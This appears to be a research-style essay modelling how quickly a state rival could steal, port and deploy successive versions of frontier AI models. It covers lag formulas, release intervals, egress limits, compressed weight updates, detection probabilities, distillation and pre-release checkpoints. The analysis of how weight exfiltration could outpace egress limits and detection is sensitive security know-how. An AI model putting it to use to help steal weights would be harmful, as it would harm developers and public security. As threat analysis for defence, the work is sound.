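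The thief has to repeat only part of the tuning. The new weights don't include any changes the thief made to the old ones, so the thief has to retrain the new weights. But the thief can reuse the training examples, which probably took up most of Microsoft's time when it adapted R1. Retraining might take hours, which leaves most of the two days for testing. By the earlier calculation, that is enough time to run about 300 long tasks, enough to rule out a serious failure rate above 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take two and a half weeks for every version.

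The new version can run on the chips that ran the old one. The thief needs more chips only if the new version is larger, or if people want to keep using the old version while engineers test the new one.

If a new model has a new architecture, the team must repeat much of the porting. The checked file is ready on day 11. If porting then takes 30 days and tuning takes another 29, as it did for Perplexity's R1 1776, the tuned model is ready on day 70 instead of day 14.

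American developers rarely reveal when they change their architecture, and a model's name doesn't reliably show whether they have. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). A thief might therefore get the capabilities of both from one file, even though Anthropic sells one widely and restricts the other to approved users.

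### When a small update could replace the full file

A thief who already has the previous version might not need the whole new file:

new weights = old weights + change

Adding the change in weights to an old copy works only if both versions of the model have the same architecture and the developer made the new one by training the old one further. The old copy must also be accurate, because adding the change won't repair damage from heavy compression.

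Even then, the change has one number for each parameter, so it is smaller than the full file only if most of those numbers are zero, very small or easy to describe. A change compressed to 1% of a 10 TB file would take up 100 GB. At the 1.3 MB per second implied by *AI 2027*, copying it would take 21 hours, compared with 90 days for the full file.

A short round of extra training might produce a change this small, but training a new model from scratch would not. Developers don't generally publish the size of these changes for frontier models, so the 1% figure is only an illustration.

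Greenblatt worried about stolen reinforcement learning, although he was unsure whether future models would get most of their value from that later training or from their initial training. If the later training matters most, an egress limit that makes the first theft very slow might do little to slow the next one.

### How far behind a persistent copier runs

Three quantities determine the average lag:

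- L is the length of the path from the start of copying to use.
- T is the time between the developer's versions.
- D is the time between the versions that the thief puts into use.

If the thief starts copying a version on the day the developer starts using it, the lag is the difference in age between the versions the two sides are using.

The developer's current version is somewhere between 0 and T days old, so its average age is T/2. The thief's version is already L days old when it goes into use and stays in use for D days, so its average age is L + D/2. Subtracting one from the other gives:

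average lag = L + (D − T)/2

Suppose the developer has a new version every 42 days and the thief's path takes 14 days. The thief can use every version, so D is also 42 days and the average lag is 14 days. The thief is one version behind for the first 14 days after each new version, then has the same version as the developer for the remaining 28.

Now suppose the path takes 70 days and the thief's team can work on only one version at a time. Version 2 appears on day 42, while the team is still busy with version 1. The team skips it and starts on version 3 on day 84. It therefore deploys every second version, D is 84, and the average lag is:

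70 + (84 − 42)/2 = 91 days

The table shows one full cycle.

| Days | Developer's version | Thief's version | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 84 | 2 | 1 | 42 |
| 84 to 126 | 3 | 1 | 84 |
| 126 to 154 | 4 | 1 | 126 |
| From day 154 | 4, then 5 | 3 | 42, then 84 |

The team is idle between days 70 and 84. It could start on version 2 on day 70, but that version would already be 28 days old. If the team always started on the newest version as soon as it finished the previous one, the average lag would be 98 days, so waiting is slightly better.

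A second team would help more. If two teams took alternate versions, the thief could deploy every version and cut the average lag to 70 days. More teams wouldn't reduce the lag further, because each version still takes 70 days. They also wouldn't help if copying were the bottleneck, because they would share the same connection.

When the thief deploys every version, D equals T and the formula no longer depends on the release interval. More frequent releases therefore don't change the average lag in days. They can increase it only if the thief stops keeping up with them.

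### How often new versions appear

The 42 days are close to the recent pace across the industry. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top place, and the median time they held it was about seven weeks.

A thief with access to one developer depends on that company's schedule. These are the intervals between models in two series from 2026, based on dates from another Epoch AI dataset.

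| Series | Release dates | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 | 5 February, 16 April, 28 May, 24 July | 70, 42, 57 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 Sol | 5 February, 5 March, 23 April, 9 July | 28, 49, 77 |

The averages are 56 days for Anthropic and 51 days for OpenAI. If T is 56 days, the copier with the 14-day path would still be 14 days behind on average, and the slower copier would be 98 days behind instead of 91.

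Anthropic has released its most capable public models less often. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Announcements* dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November, at most ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

A rival with access to several developers would have more versions to choose from, but those versions might come out at about the same time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a site for system administrators, lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days. Their architectures probably differ, so the rival would have to do some of the porting separately for each company's model.

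Public releases also leave out versions that developers use only internally. If a thief can copy those, T could be much shorter than these dates suggest.

### What a day of lag costs

At about 15 ECI points a year, a 14-day lag equals a gap of about 0.6 points, and a 91-day lag equals about 3.7. The 0.6-point gap is too small to measure reliably, because Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5 alone spans more than six points. The 3.7-point gap is roughly the difference between GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026).

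The best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to the same dataset. Earlier models, which didn't reason at length before answering, improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and estimates that progress became 90% faster. The two analyses divide the models differently, but both show a large acceleration.

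The same number of days therefore costs more capability than it used to.

| Rate of progress | Cost of 14 days | Cost of 91 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year, as before reasoning models | 0.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 15 points a year, about the recent rate | 0.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 30 points a year, if progress doubled again | 1.2 points | 7.5 points |

If AI systems speed up AI research, each extra month spent copying, porting or testing will put the thief further behind than it does now.

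### What happens when access ends

A thief who takes only one snapshot falls further behind with every new version. On the same 42-day schedule, the developer is using version 5 after 180 days, and the thief's version 1 is 168 days, or about 7 points, behind. After a year, the developer is using version 9, and the gap has grown to 336 days, or nearly 14 points. In practice, the thief would switch to a model of their own before then.

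Detection can turn a persistent copier into a thief with one snapshot. If the thief has a chance p of losing access each day, the chance q of still having it when the next version appears 42 days later is:

q = (1 − p)⁴²

The thief can start to copy at least one later version with probability q, at least two with probability q², and so on. Adding these probabilities gives an average of q ÷ (1 − q) later versions.

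| Daily chance of losing access | Chance of still having access after 42 days | Average number of later versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 23 |
| 1% | 66% | 1.9 |
| 3.3%, or 1 in 30 | 24% | 0.3 |

Brown and colleagues guessed 0.1% for a single transfer, and at that rate a thief could keep copying for years. The last row is closer to *AI 2027*. In his supplement to the scenario, Dean expected the American government to find out about the theft within a month. A thief who copied a model on its first day and lost access after 30 days wouldn't get the next version.

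The calculation assumes that access ends completely and that the daily risk stays the same. A developer that notices something suspicious might only tighten its egress limit, which would lengthen L without ending the copying. The risk could also rise each time the thief starts another large transfer.

### Whether the rival in *AI 2027* would steal again

*AI 2027* has China stop at stealing Agent-2, but later called that decision "a toss up" and said it was very plausible that China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4.

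They gave two main reasons. OpenBrain and the American government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower to prepare. China also stayed only two to three months behind through 2027, so it had less to gain from stealing again.

Those reasons are stronger together. In the scenario, copying Agent-3 would take more than three months. By then, China's own models would have reached about the same level, and the stolen model would still need to be ported and tested. Under those assumptions, a second theft would gain China almost nothing.

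Greenblatt, who commented on the scenario before its publication, guessed that China would have stolen the later training of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights too. He thought a single theft was plausible but less likely. He also noted that OpenBrain had only three main models before its security became very good in December 2027, so even two thefts would give China most of them.

The disagreement is mostly about L, the time copying takes. If it is over three months, the paper's conclusion that another theft isn't worth the effort is correct. If better compression or a compact update cuts it to two weeks, China could reduce its lag from two or three months to about two weeks, which would be valuable when progress is so fast.

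Dean himself expected that improving security from a level that stops criminal groups to one that stops the most capable states would take about 12 months, even as a top government priority. A determined state might still succeed on a second attempt before that work was finished. Greenblatt's guess so far seems slightly more likely, provided that the thief needs much less than the full file, but neither side offered a measurement that would settle the question.

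The scenario also shows how one snapshot can have a lasting effect. Dean put China about six months behind before the theft, and the scenario puts it two to three months behind afterwards. Agent-2 soon became outdated, but China could still use it to speed up its own research.

### The lag without stolen weights

How much these results matter depends on how far behind the rival would otherwise be. A study by Edwards and Emberson, published on 29 May 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. The average difference was 8 ECI points.

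Four months is a low estimate of the lag, because Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up when the older closed model wasn't significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag grew to six months. Dividing 8 points by 15 points a year also gives about six months.

The real gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But some of the private tests relied on outside companies to run the open models, and if those companies ran them badly, the gap could look larger than it is.

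Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Mahmood gave Congress this estimate in April. The estimate covers a longer period than the four-month figure, so the two don't contradict each other.

The gap had narrowed by the summer. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July, about 5 points below Fable 5 and slightly above GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released 161 days earlier.

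| Position | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Persistent copier with a 14-day path | 14 days |
| Persistent copier with a 70-day path and two teams | 70 days |
| Persistent copier with a 70-day path and one team | 91 days |
| Best open models in early 2026, lenient test | about 120 days |
| Best open models in early 2026, strict test | about 180 days |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | about 210 days |

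The fast copier gains three and a half to six and a half months over open models, and the slowest gains one to four months. On the lenient estimate, stealing, porting and testing every second version would put the slowest copier only a month ahead.

Mahmood also repeated a claim that industry insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. If a Chinese company were putting each stolen version into its public products within two weeks, China's best public models would probably not be months behind. An intelligence service could still be using stolen models in secret, and Epoch AI's scores wouldn't show it.

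### Copying a model through its answers

Even without stolen weights, the lag may reflect copying through distillation, in which a developer asks one model large numbers of questions and trains another on its answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but American companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that these exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek had used only 6.4 billion tokens to teach R1 by example.

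At roughly 4 bytes per token, Lambert's range is 0.6 to 1.6 TB of text. The upper figure is about the size of Kimi K3's weights. An egress limit that treats this text as ordinary customer traffic wouldn't stop it.

Distillation lets a rival choose the new model's architecture, so it has no foreign design to port. The rival also doesn't have to enter the developer's systems, and it can switch quickly when the developer releases a newer model. CNAS reported that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

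The full delay is longer than those 24 hours because the rival still has to collect the answers, train on them and test the result. It has to repeat all of this for the next model. The distilled model may learn only some of the original's abilities, whereas stolen weights contain all of them. Distillation also needs a model the rival can question, so it can't start while only the developer's staff have access.

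It is unclear how much distillation reduces China's lag. Mahmood argued that independent research would be unlikely to keep Chinese models so consistently a few months behind. But the gap ranged from four to 14 months, which isn't very consistent. Published research or similar growth in computing power could also keep the gap fairly steady.

A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled answers and once without. CNAS estimated that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and noted that outsiders don't have the necessary data. It also pointed out that Chinese models are closest to American ones on practical subjects such as coding, which could mean that they learned from American answers or that Chinese companies put more effort into those subjects.

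Developers are trying to make distillation harder. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic introduced its strongest protections yet with Fable 5.2. If these work, rivals without stolen weights could fall further behind, and stealing the weights would become more worthwhile. A thief could also distil from the stolen model without account limits or monitoring. A single snapshot could then improve the thief's own models even after the developer had released a newer model.

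### Copying a version before its release

A persistent copier doesn't have to wait for a public release. As with a single theft, the copier's lead over the public is R minus the copier's lag behind the developer, where R is the time between the developer's first internal use of a model and its public release.

If R is 30 days, the copier who averages 14 days behind the developer is 16 days ahead of the public, and the one who averages 91 days behind the developer is 61 days behind the public. If R is 120 days, the first copier is 106 days ahead of the public and the second is 29 days ahead.

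Developers seldom publish R, but a model's training data cutoff gives an upper limit. TecAdmin lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. If that is right, Anthropic finished the model at most about 160 days before releasing it. The actual interval was probably much shorter, because training and testing also took time.

A thief could start even earlier, with a checkpoint from the middle of training. The checkpoint would normally have the same architecture as the finished model, so the thief could use it to prepare the software and swap in the finished weights later. A new architecture therefore wouldn't necessarily add a month of porting after the final version appeared.

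If a developer never releases a model to everyone, the public may have to wait for a later model that matches it. Until then, a thief could have a capability that most of the developer's paying customers lack, even with a 91-day lag.
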